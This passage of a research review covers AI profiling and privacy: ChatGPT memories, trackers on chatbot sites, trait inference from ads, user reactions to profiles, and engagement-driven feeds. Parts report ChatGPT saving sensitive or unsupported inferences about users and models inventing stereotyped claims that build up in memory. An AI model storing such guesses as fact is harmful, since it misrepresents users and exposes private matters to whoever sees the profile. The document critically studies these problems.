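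Labelling errors have an even larger effect on the figures for individuals. Of the people with memories, 54% had at least one entry that GPT-4o labelled as especially sensitive, and 35% had one about health. These people had an average of 32 entries each. If GPT-4o wrongly labelled 2% of harmless entries as sensitive, someone with 32 harmless entries would have a 48% chance of having at least one mislabelled.

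Some entries are unmistakably sensitive, however, such as one in Italian recording that the user has rheumatoid arthritis. OpenAI says on its help page that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks, so Dash and colleagues see a gap between policy and practice. Part of the gap could come from requests that the keyword search missed, or from entries older than the policy.

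GPT-4o's psychological labels matched the researchers' own labels 93% of the time, so the 52% figure is more reliable, but it may make the entries seem more intimate than they are. Of the entries with psychological content, 73% recorded a desire, which the researchers defined to include any preference, wish or goal, so "prefers short answers" would count. About 7% of all entries recorded an emotion, for example that a user sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family.

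### False memories

Dash and colleagues found that, on average, 84% of the words in a memory also appeared in the person's history, which included earlier memories as well as messages. They describe this figure as the share of memories directly grounded in what users said, which it doesn't measure. Common words such as "user" and "is" raise the overlap, and an earlier false memory could make a later one seem well supported. The overlap was 63% when the researchers used only the user's messages in the same conversation, and 47% when they used only the message that triggered the memory.

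A second test comes closer to measuring accuracy. GPT-4o compared each memory with the person's history and judged how well the history supported it:

- 77% repeated or paraphrased something the user had said.
- 14% followed logically from it.
- 5% had weak support.
- 4% had no support or contradicted the history.

ChatGPT saved the weakly supported memory "User likes Nirvana" after a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana". This was a reasonable guess, but the user had not said it.

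The last two groups make up 9% of the entries, or about 185. Some of these may be correct, because GPT-4o could not see users' uploaded files. In one case it found no support for a user's name, which probably came from an uploaded CV. A memory can also match the conversation but be wrong about the person, since people ask questions on behalf of relatives and write fiction.

The study shows that ChatGPT stores poorly supported inferences about real people, but it did not examine whether ChatGPT later acted on them. HorizonBench and PersonaMem-v3 show that outdated beliefs about a user can make an assistant's answers worse, but their users were invented or composite. A wrong guess about whether someone likes Nirvana would do little harm, but one about whether they have depression could matter a great deal if an employer saw it.

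### Rewording a question to reveal less

Dash and colleagues also built Attribution Shield, a tool that warns people what ChatGPT might remember from a message before they send it. It uses an open language model to predict the memory, then suggests a less personal wording of the message. In one of their training examples, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

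The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 messages that had led to memories. GPT-4o judged that 94% of the first version's reworded questions, and all of the second's, linked the topic less closely to the user. The researchers judged that ChatGPT's answers remained as useful for 87% of the first version's questions and 91% of the second's.

The researchers didn't test whether ChatGPT would have saved fewer memories after the rewording. A less personal question can still reveal personal information. If Nora asks which cheeses are unsafe in pregnancy, ChatGPT could guess that she is pregnant, and OpenAI would still have the question on her account. Rewording also doesn't suit questions whose answers depend on personal details, such as whether someone's own blood test results suggest diabetes.

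### Memories that users cannot read

*Tracking Conversations* (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's help page as of April 2026, that ChatGPT can use both saved memories and information it infers from past chats. Users can switch off either kind of memory, but they can view and delete individual items only among the saved memories.

The donated histories contained records of saved memories only, so Dash and colleagues' figures leave out whatever ChatGPT infers from past chats, which is the part users are least able to check.

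### Guessing traits from Facebook advertisements

People can also reveal information without writing anything. Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel showed in 2013 that Facebook Likes could predict private traits, but such studies needed large labelled datasets to train a model. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested whether an ordinary language model could guess such traits just from the advertisements Facebook showed someone.

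One study used 435,314 ad views that a browser plugin recorded from the Facebook feeds of 891 Australian volunteers between 2021 and 2023. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash summarised what the ads in each browsing session suggested about the person, then used all of the summaries to guess six traits. The researchers checked the guesses against the volunteers' answers to a questionnaire about themselves.

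The researchers compared these guesses with baselines from the Australian census and an election study. One baseline always guesses the most common answer in the population, which is a weak comparison because the volunteers were very unlike the population. The last column of the table instead shows the result of always guessing the most common answer among the volunteers, calculated from their questionnaires.

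| Trait | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Most common answer in the population | Most common answer among the volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 75% | 36% | 64% |
| Age (seven brackets) | 41% | 21% | 21% |
| Education | 45% | 22% | 42% |
| Employment | 62% | 57% | 57% |
| Party preference | 40% | 3% | 37% |
| Income (twelve brackets) | 9% | 9% | 16% |

For party preference, the population baseline always guesses the Liberal–National Coalition, which only 28 of the 891 volunteers preferred. Always guessing Labor would have been right 37% of the time, so Gemini's 40% accuracy is a small improvement. Gemini's advantage was also small for education and employment, and it did worse than the simple guess for income. Its advantage was large only for gender and age, and its age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average.

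The ads did contain some political information. Gemini scored 24% on macro F1, which gives each party preference equal weight, while always guessing Labor would score about 11%. But Gemini was still wrong about the party preference of six in ten people.

Six human judges also guessed the same traits for 100 browsing sessions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model for education and employment, scored 51% and 53%, while the humans averaged 34% and 38%. For party preference, the humans averaged 25% and the six models scored between 25% and 32%. Always guessing Labor would have scored higher than all of them. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the humans saw images of the ads while the models read detailed descriptions.

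Cost may matter more than accuracy to someone who wants to profile many people. The researchers estimate that their method was 223 times cheaper than human judges and 52 times faster. They warn that a browser extension with permission to read web pages, such as an ad blocker or a coupon finder, could secretly collect the ads. In 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers target people by health, politics and other sensitive categories, but this kind of profiling is still possible because Meta's system can still show different ads to different groups. The study simulated such an attack and did not find an extension carrying one out.

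Pseudonyms don't offer much protection either. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system that infers personal attributes from the public activity of pseudonymous accounts. In tests on two real datasets and a synthetic one, it was highly effective at inferring sensitive attributes, including some that could help identify the person. The main difference from earlier profiling is that nobody has to read the posts, so people whose accounts would never have interested a human investigator can still be profiled.

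### How conversations reach trackers

Many chatbot websites use trackers, which are scripts from advertising and analytics companies that usually report the title and address of each page someone visits. On a shop's website, the title might be "Cotton pram blanket". On a chatbot's website, each conversation usually has its own page, and the service often creates the title by summarising the user's question. A tracker that reports page titles can therefore reveal what the person asked about.

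Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, looked for such leaks in nine services. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter*, lists these as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI. The researchers identified 44 outside organisations across the services. Six of the nine websites and three of the eight Android apps sent out conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots, often with identifiers that could link them to a user.

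A leaked link to an AI conversation exposes the whole text if the link is public, but shows only that the conversation exists if no one except the account holder can open it. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* (2026) reports that Grok and Perplexity sent weakly protected links to trackers such as Meta's. Grok also exposed the exact text of messages to TikTok.

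Critics have objected to how the institute presented its early findings. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner argues that only Grok and some Perplexity settings sent links that could let trackers read a conversation, and points out that the institute had no evidence that any tracker had done so. The later manuscript covers more services and more kinds of data, but it still documents only what data was sent, not what the recipients did with it.

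Refusing cookies helps only partly. Rijo (2026), in *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers*, reports that 80.8% of the outside services stayed active after a user rejected cookies. Many of those services may never receive anything from a conversation, so this figure isn't the share of leaks that continued.

*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, measured how often trackers could link a conversation to a named person. In May 2026, the researchers tested 42 chatbots, including 17 for education, health or legal advice. They used test accounts in the United States and accepted all cookies. Twenty-one chatbots sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine of those also sent the exact text of prompts.

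For 15 of the 21, the same company received both the user's email address and something from the conversation. In eight of these cases, both arrived in the same request or with a shared identifier, so the company could easily connect them. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the title and the email address together to Meta and to ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Some health chatbots passed on the full text of a message about anxiety and trouble sleeping, and some legal chatbots passed on prompts about immigration status.

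Some companies have since fixed the problem. During the study, trackers on ChatGPT's website sent conversation titles to Meta and email addresses to Google. OpenAI has removed those trackers, Grok has removed its trackers too, and TheLawGPT changed its settings after the researchers contacted it.

In all of these tests, real services sent sensitive text to other companies, but researchers supplied the text. There is separate evidence that ordinary users type private things into chatbots. *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of conversations people had shared by link, found that 60% of the private disclosures in longer conversations came in the final quarter. The study suggests that people may become less careful as they go on, though they may just need to give more details as their questions become more specific.

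AI assistants that work inside a web browser can expose personal information, as chatbot websites can. UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* reports tests of nine such assistants, which often collected sensitive information and shared it with trackers.

### What companies use to choose advertisements

A company that owns both a chatbot and an advertising business doesn't need an outside tracker to pass data between them. Jazlan and colleagues found no outside companies receiving data from Meta AI or Gemini. But Meta uses conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements in most regions. Gemini sent page titles to Google Analytics, which Google owns, though the network traffic can't show whether Google uses those titles to choose advertisements.

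OpenAI uses less of what it knows about a person to choose ads, at least by default. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its policy as of August 2026. ChatGPT may show ads to people on the Free and Go plans. It chooses them based on the topic of the current conversation, the user's general location and the type of device, and does not use memories or past chats.

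OpenAI plans to ask users before personalising advertisements. If they agree, it will also use their activity in ChatGPT, including the advertisements they interacted with and context from their conversations. Suppose Nora asks about prams on Monday and pasta on Tuesday. By default, she might see an advertisement for prams on Monday, but that conversation would not cause her to see one on Tuesday. If she opts in, she could see pram advertisements while asking about pasta.

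OpenAI says that advertisers cannot see chats or memories and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. But if a company advertises vitamins only in conversations about pregnancy, it can guess that anyone who clicks through to its website was discussing pregnancy.

### Exposing a change in someone's life

Most of these studies measured traits that change slowly, so they provide less evidence about whether profiles can expose a pregnancy, an illness or a job loss. Chen and colleagues tried to infer whether people had jobs, but not whether anyone had just lost one. Their method also made little use of timing. When they shuffled the order of each person's browsing sessions, Gemini's accuracy on employment fell only from 62.0% to 61.4%.

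The closest test of whether chatbots expose a life change comes from Jazlan and colleagues, who typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots from newly created accounts. Fifteen sent other companies a link or an identifier for the conversation, which doesn't reveal the topic by itself. Some of the fifteen also revealed the topic, including these four:

- **Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn** sent the question and part of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets website owners replay visits. Clarity also received the name and email address of the account, because they appeared on the screen.
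- **Claude** put a keyword from the question in the page title, which went to the customer-support service Intercom. Intercom also received the account's name and email address.

Seven of the 20 chatbots offered a private mode. The researchers found no conversation text or user identity reaching an outside company when that mode was on.

The test accounts did not belong to anyone who was pregnant, so the study shows how a pregnancy could become known but does not document a real case. The question is also ambiguous, because someone who types it may be hoping for a negative result or buying the test for a friend. A company that added "pregnant" to that person's profile could be recording a false inference rather than a real change.

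There is better evidence that companies store or infer such changes. One of the memories in Dash and colleagues' data records that a user was preparing for a job interview. The donated histories include dates, so anyone with access to that account could work out roughly when the person started looking for work. Target analysed purchases to identify pregnant customers, and Kozaczuk and colleagues identified some new parents from their Amazon purchases. None of these studies tracked what happened afterwards, such as whether an employer or relative learned of a change someone was trying to keep private.

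## Whether people recognise and accept their profiles

Researchers can check some parts of a profile, such as age, against a record, but for interests and habits they mostly have to ask the person. Her answers can show whether she recognises the profile, meaning she agrees it describes her, and whether she accepts that a company holds and uses it. She might reject "enjoys camping" as wrong but not mind seeing it in her profile, or agree with "pregnant" but be furious to find it there.

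### Lists of advertising interests

Early audits looked at the interest lists that companies use to target advertisements. In *Quantity vs. Quality*, Bashir, Farooq and colleagues (2019) recruited 220 people in Pakistan and the United States and used their browsers to collect their profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers. Facebook listed an average of 524 interests per person and Google 42. Participants each rated about 20 randomly chosen interests from their own lists and reported strong interest in only 27% of them. Companies' profiles of the same person also differed and, apart from Facebook's very long lists, one company's profile of a typical user usually covered no more than a quarter of the topics in another's.

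In *Overprofiling Analysis on Major Internet Players* (2024), Caravaca, González-Cabañas and colleagues repeated the exercise with 154 people, who together scored 45,310 interests from 1 to 5 without seeing which company had assigned each one. For comparison, the researchers listed the 25 most common topics among the websites each person had visited in the past two months.

| Source of the list | Median interests per person | Share scored 4 or 5 |
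| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple list of browsing topics | 25 | 47% |
| LinkedIn | 67 | 42% |
| Google | 43 | 40% |
| Facebook | 317 | 39% |
| Twitter (now X) | 230 | 37% |

The simple list did best, but the comparison favours it because its topics are broad, and more people will agree with "food" than with "steak sauce". It also has only each person's most frequent topics, while the companies' lists include weak guesses. Caravaca and colleagues concluded from the advertisements people received that the platforms can tell which interests are more relevant, so the full lists may look worse than the parts that advertisers use most.

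People rate their profiles more favourably when they judge the whole list at once. Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, asked 133 people about the interests Google had assigned them. About half (65) called the list moderately or extremely accurate, and only three called it not at all accurate. These ratings are consistent with the item-by-item scores, because someone who sees 17 good guesses among 43 may well call the list moderately accurate. An interest can also accurately reflect what she searched for without being something she cares about.

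In 2018, the Pew Research Center asked a national sample of American Facebook users to look at their own lists. 74% had not known that the list existed, 59% said it described them at least somewhat accurately, and 51% were not comfortable that Facebook had made it. At least 10% were therefore uncomfortable with a list they considered at least somewhat accurate. In 2023, Pew asked American adults about data privacy in general, without showing them profiles, and 67% said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data.

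### Deezer's listeners and their taste profiles

Readable profiles contain broader claims than lists of interests do. In the Deezer study described earlier, Sguerra and colleagues asked 64 Deezer employees to rate written descriptions of musical taste from 1 to 7. Three language models (Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each wrote four profiles of every participant, based on the past 30, 90, 180 and 365 days of listening. The researchers mixed these 12 profiles with five that described other people.

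Participants rated their own profiles higher than the other people's. This comparison matters because people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves. In an experiment published in 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what he said were individual personality profiles. They all received the same text and rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average. Similarly, "Enjoys a diverse mix of music" would suit most Deezer users, so participants would rate it about as highly in a stranger's profile as in their own. Sguerra and colleagues therefore measured how far each rating of a participant's own profile exceeded that participant's median rating for the other people's profiles.

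The length of the time window made no significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.191), though the test may have missed a small difference. Its reported degrees of freedom correspond to 1,088 ratings, all 17 from each person, so it seems to include ratings of other people's profiles, where the window would hardly matter. Still, a description based on the past year seems to be about as recognisable as one based on the past month, so a high rating is little evidence that a profile is up to date.

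Scores differed significantly between language models, and Llama's profiles scored highest. Although the instructions discouraged naming artists, Llama's profiles often did, and some participants liked that. In one published example, a listener had played Latin pop, electronic music and some tracks made for sleeping. Gemini's profile included the observation that the person seemed to use music for relaxation, and the listener gave it 7. The other two models' profiles, based on the same tracks, got 4 each.

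Profiles with a lot of rap scored lower with all three models, while those with a lot of metal scored higher. Both patterns remained after the researchers adjusted for age, long-term tastes and range of listening. They could not tell whether the cause was poor genre data or the way the models describe rap. Either way, rap fans could consistently get worse profiles than metal fans, although a sample of 64 is small for comparing genres.

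### Why a recognisable profile can be incomplete or useless

Sguerra and colleagues also tested whether the profiles helped to recommend music. For each listener, a system had to find 10 tracks the person had played, mixed in with 1,000 they had not, using only the text of the profile and descriptions of the tracks. Among profiles written by Gemini or Llama, the ones people rated higher did slightly better, but this pattern was not clear for DeepSeek. Longer windows improved the results for Gemini and DeepSeek, partly because the researchers drew the test tracks from the whole year.

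A weak link makes sense because the rating and the test measure different things. "Likes pop and electronic music" may be true of someone and still not help the system choose between thousands of pop and electronic tracks. A list of obscure subgenres might help the system more but mean nothing to the listener.

A profile can also be true but incomplete. One participant usually listened to a lot of reggae but found that none of the descriptions mentioned it. Similarly, Nora could agree in June that she likes cooking and travel, so she would give a good rating to a profile listing only those two, even though it missed the largest change of the year. To test completeness, researchers would have to ask people what is missing or have them list their interests before they see the profile.

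### How ChatGPT users reacted to inferences about themselves

Monteiro and colleagues studied acceptance as well as accuracy, with 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States. Their tool drew inferences from up to 100 of each person's recent conversations. In each of six categories, such as relationships and goals, participants chose one inference that stood out, and the tool added the one it scored as most sensitive of the rest. Each person had 12 inferences except one, who had 11, for a total of 215.

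The 18 participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Afterwards they scored 4.3 out of 5 for feeling interested and 1.7 for upset. One compared the tool to a journal that revealed patterns they had missed. But 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Most of the inferences that made participants uncomfortable were wrong. Participants were uncomfortable with 22 of roughly 34 inaccurate inferences (about 65%), but with 15 of 166 accurate ones (9%). In one case, the tool took a detail from a job description that someone had pasted into a chat and treated it as a fact about that person. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request. The accurate but unwelcome inferences included one about legal records related to a participant's gender identity and one about unpublished research.

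People also objected when the tool used material for a purpose they had not expected. One participant had brainstormed ideas for a course on acting in business, and the tool inferred an interest in acting. People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprising. Comfort averaged 1.7 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, and 3.2 for the 12 that they found intrusive but unsurprising.

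Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the assistant's provider, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. Several participants reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the provider and got something in return. This fits Nissenbaum's view that it matters who receives the information.

However, the questions described the provider using inferences to improve conversations and advertisers using them to target ads. Because both the recipient and the use differed, the results can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the inferences or to the inferences being used for advertising. The study also didn't measure how people would feel about a provider using inferences to choose the ads itself.

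The sample probably makes people look more relaxed about inferred profiles than they are. Participants were mostly young and familiar with AI, and they had agreed to upload their chat histories. Someone who would hate to see such inferences is unlikely to volunteer. The 77% accuracy figure also covers a selection of inferences rather than a random sample. The researchers' tool produced these inferences, so the figure does not measure what ChatGPT infers. Participants did not rate inferences about strangers for comparison, so the figure may partly reflect statements that are true of most people. For example, "may feel work pressure while sick" could suit almost anyone with a job.

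### Anticipating what a model can infer

If surprise makes an inference feel creepy, it matters whether people can predict what a model will infer. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested this with 240 Americans. Each participant read four short texts and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes, including age, occupation and relationship status. Only one attribute could be inferred from each text, but participants didn't know this.

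Participants rated the right attribute as likely or very likely 48% of the time, compared with 40% for someone choosing randomly among the five answers. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%). 8% of participants got all four attributes right, and 14% missed all four.

Someone who answered "likely" to everything would score 100% on that measure, so the researchers also calculated a score that gives equal weight to spotting the right attribute and ruling out the other seven. Participants averaged 0.58. The researchers compared this with 0.40 for random answers, but a person who always gave the same answer would score 0.50, so the participants' real advantage was small. They often expected a model to infer things it could not, and they also made the opposite mistake.

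When participants learned the right answer, 44% were at least slightly concerned about all four texts and 28% were not concerned about any. The texts were synthetic and described strangers, so people may react more strongly to inferences about themselves.

Participants then tried to reword the texts so that a model could no longer infer the attribute. They succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT, given a simple instruction, succeeded 50% of the time. The model inferred that one writer was a taxi driver from a remark that people respected the writer more for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, which left the clue in place. Replacing specific details with general ones worked better than paraphrasing.

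Yu, Símon and Wilson (2026), in *The Neighborhood*, had 262 participants spend at least five minutes on an invented social network where language models wrote all the other users' posts. They then offered each participant a report in which GPT-4o guessed their age, gender, region and personality from their activity there, and produced 218 reports.

The guesses matched participants' records on the recruitment site for 78% of people on gender and 43% on age. The age result is not very impressive, since guessing 25 to 34 for everyone would have been right for 37%. Some people had typed their location into their profile, which made their region easy to guess.

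People described correct guesses with words such as "impressed", "surprised" and "freaked out". Some were pleased when the model thought they were younger than they were. Afterwards, 56.7% said they expected to think more carefully about what they do online, but the researchers didn't check whether they did. Most or all of the 44 people without reports had declined one, and they may be the people who mind profiling most.

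### Profiles built from three facts

A model can also produce a detailed profile from very little evidence. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 language models three facts about each of 150 invented people. One person was a software engineer who had been rock climbing and whose cat had knocked over a coffee. The models then did six tasks for each person, such as choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's home.

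Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into 143,616 claims and sorted them into four groups: claims that repeated a given fact, reasonable one-step inferences, stereotypes, and claims with no basis. The last two groups made up between 35% and 49% of each model's claims, averaging 42%. Their share ranged from 27% for gifts to 58% for homes, where one such claim might be that a software engineer has a modern, functional flat.

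To check these labels, an independent person sorted 400 of the claims without seeing Claude's answers or which model had made each claim. The person and Claude agreed on whether the evidence supported a claim 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.90. The sample had equal numbers of claims from each of Claude's four groups, unlike the full set. Weighting the results to match the full set suggests the person would have called about 46% of all claims unsupported, slightly more than Claude did. Because only one person checked the labels, the study can't show how often people would agree with each other.

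A claim labelled unsupported could still be true, because Claude used that label even when the claim matched details of the invented person that the model had not seen. The rules were also strict. If someone asked for a weekend itinerary, the claim that they were planning a trip counted as unsupported, because the researchers did not treat the request as evidence.

The tasks also encouraged invention, since describing a stranger's home from three facts requires making things up. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer, Claude judged only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers incorrect. In the study of saved ChatGPT memories, about 9% lacked good support. The 42% figure is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate in stored profiles, but it shows what can get into a profile if a system saves its own creative writing as fact.

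A small pilot suggests how inferred claims could build up in a profile. Models updated a written memory over eight messages from each of two invented people. GPT-5.5's memory grew from about 19 inferred attributes to 125. It kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The researchers had instructed the models to keep earlier entries unless a new message contradicted them, which encouraged growth but didn't justify keeping that entry. An analyst comparing the first and last versions would find a large change in the profile, mostly because the model had added guesses.

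### How well people know themselves

All the ratings in these studies depend on people being good judges of their own interests. Advertisers might doubt that they are, since someone may not realise that she wants a new car until she sees an advertisement for one. Bashir and colleagues tested this by asking whether people had found related advertisements useful. People mostly did not find advertisements useful when they were linked to interests they had rated as irrelevant. But each person gave both answers in the same survey, so someone unaware of an interest could have misjudged both. Records of what people later bought would be better evidence.

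One participant in Deezer's study was sad that their profile didn't mention carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they loved but rarely streamed because good tracks were hard to find. The profile matched their listening history, and they were probably also right about their own taste. A low rating from this person would reflect missing data rather than a bad summary or poor self-knowledge.

People can also be too ready to agree with a profile. They may accept a plausible inference about their motives because they have no better explanation, and seeing the messages behind it could make it more convincing even if it is wrong. Asking people to describe themselves before they see a profile would reduce this problem. Another Deezer participant suggested a similar comparison, between what they had declared and what their listening history showed.

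## When behaviour and stated wishes disagree

Suppose the app has an accurate record of every video Nora finished. On most nights in June she watched arguments about infant sleep training until one in the morning, so sleep training is at the top of her profile. If someone asked her at breakfast, she would say she wants to see less of it. The app goes wrong when it treats what she watched as a request for more.

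In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare this mistake to a party host refilling a bowl of crisps because a guest emptied it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. They argue that a platform would face this problem even if it cared only about its users' happiness, not advertising revenue.

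### The two-selves model

Their model divides a person into two selves. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, while a reflective self thinks ahead and holds the person's lasting values. After each item, one of two things happens:

1. With probability p, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes straight to the next one without considering whether to stop.
2. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay or leave.

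Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self until she has had enough, and nothing after that. After each item, she still wants more with probability q, which they call the content's span. For every item, she also gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing, such as sleeping.

A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each. In the second, she has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. This lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and she loses W on each. Adding the parts together gives the average session length, T, and her average welfare, S:

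T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and does not open it if S would be negative. The platform can measure T but not S.

### More time with lower or higher welfare

Suppose each video is worth 3 units to Nora's reflective self, W is 1, and at first nothing in the feed appeals to her impulsive self. With a span of 0.8, she watches five videos on average and gains 2 units from each. The platform then tries two changes.

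| Feed | v | q | p | Videos per session | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 7 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

Both changes lengthen her sessions from five videos to eight. With the first, she didn't want the three extra videos, and each one leaves her one unit worse off. With the second, she wanted all eight. The two changes would look equally successful in an experiment that compared only session lengths.

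As the platform makes the feed harder to put down, her sessions get longer. At a moreishness of 0.9 she watches 14 videos and is only 1 unit better off than if she had never opened the app. Her welfare reaches zero at a moreishness of 10/11 (about 0.909), and beyond that she stops using the app. A platform that tracked session length would see her sessions lengthen steadily until she suddenly left.

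Moreish content isn't always bad, because a video that is hard to put down may also be better. Suppose v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. Nora's welfare then increases until p is about 0.55, where she watches about six videos and gains 11.5 units, and falls after that. Her longest sessions, of about 20 videos, come when p is 0.94 and her welfare is back to zero.

Users can also spend more time and benefit less without any impulsive scrolling. Raghavan (2022), in a plain-language summary with the same title, gives the example of someone looking for a tutorial. One clear video would answer her question, but a series of confusing ones keeps her watching longer. If v were 1.5 and q were 0.9, Nora would watch ten videos instead of five and get half the benefit.

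Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the most engaging feed is not the best one for the user, it either is more moreish than the best feed or has a longer span and a lower value. They also prove that maximising engagement does little harm if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

The model assumes, rather than shows, that the reflective self's values are the person's real ones. It also holds tastes fixed, so it doesn't cover feeds that change what people want. Experiments are needed to determine how far real feeds resemble crisps or salad.

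### What Twitter users said about their tweets

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in PNAS Nexus in 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see more like it.

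Overall, readers rated the tweets the algorithm chose slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022), but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18 standard deviations (p = 0.005). The political tweets it chose were much angrier (0.75 standard deviations), and its selection made readers feel worse about their political opponents.

Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. But in the audit, people rated the two feeds almost equally overall and rated the engagement-based feed slightly lower for politics. Because both differences were small, the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking mostly gives people things they don't want.

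The algorithm had influenced which accounts people followed, so the chronological feed was not a neutral comparison either. Participants also judged every tweet in a survey, whereas someone scrolling would skip many.

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. This feed was bound to score well on stated wishes, so the useful result is its content. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's feed. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

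Following stated wishes could therefore narrow what people see. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the feed had much less hostility and did not show people more tweets from their own side. But they could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, while a platform could choose from many more.

### Feeds built by 20 young adults

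In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young American adults one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts to show how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

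In interviews, 20 participants each chose an invented person, such as a young activist or an undecided voter, and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. They then compared it with a feed that ranked the posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than random feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources near the top. One participant called the engagement feed a "war zone", and most found their own feeds more satisfying.

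The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers excluded four people for not showing one. That selection also helps explain why the remaining participants' coins and behaviour disagreed. The paper's recruitment figures imply that 34 of 38 people showed a gap, but the test was lenient because it counted anyone who engaged with a type of low-quality news and then gave that type no more than one coin. If each post represented its own type, an even split would give each type 1.25 coins, so giving one coin would be weak evidence of rejection.

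The comparison also favoured the participants' own feeds, because they had just made them and the other feed was not personalised for anybody. Participants were choosing for someone else, so they may have recommended more balanced news than they would want themselves. This could help explain why their feeds mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement feed did, while Milli and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own tweets favoured their own side.

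Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, thinking as a social media company would. The other two sincerely wanted trustworthy, educational news but didn't know which outlets were reliable, so wanting it didn't help them much.

### Experiments that ranked feeds by stated wishes

A better test would change people's real feeds to match their stated wishes, then measure their satisfaction and use. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) came close to this with Compass, a browser extension for YouTube Shorts. Users tell Compass what they want to see more of or avoid, and it also suggests preferences based on their behaviour. For example, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, Compass offers to create an "avoid video games" preference. It then steers the feed by simulating viewing that matches these preferences and by adding or removing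 videos itself.

In a 10-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version that left them to state and update their wishes without prompting.

| Average result | Compass | Comparison version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the feed that users wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on wanted content | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to stated preferences per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
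| Perceived control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

People in the comparison group spent about a fifth of their time on wanted videos, almost exactly the share of such videos in their feed. Compass users, whose feed offered more wanted videos, spent most of their time on them. This suggests that the comparison group's behaviour partly reflected what was available, though an analyst with only their viewing logs might conclude that they preferred the other videos.

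The researchers call their results suggestive because they had only 15 participants, from a university population. Both groups could state their wishes, so the experiment tested the value of prompting people and acting on their answers automatically. It did not compare stated wishes with behaviour as a basis for ranking.

In *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025), 15 users of the social network Bluesky built feeds from written descriptions over several weeks. They felt more in control and found relevant posts, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found a burden.

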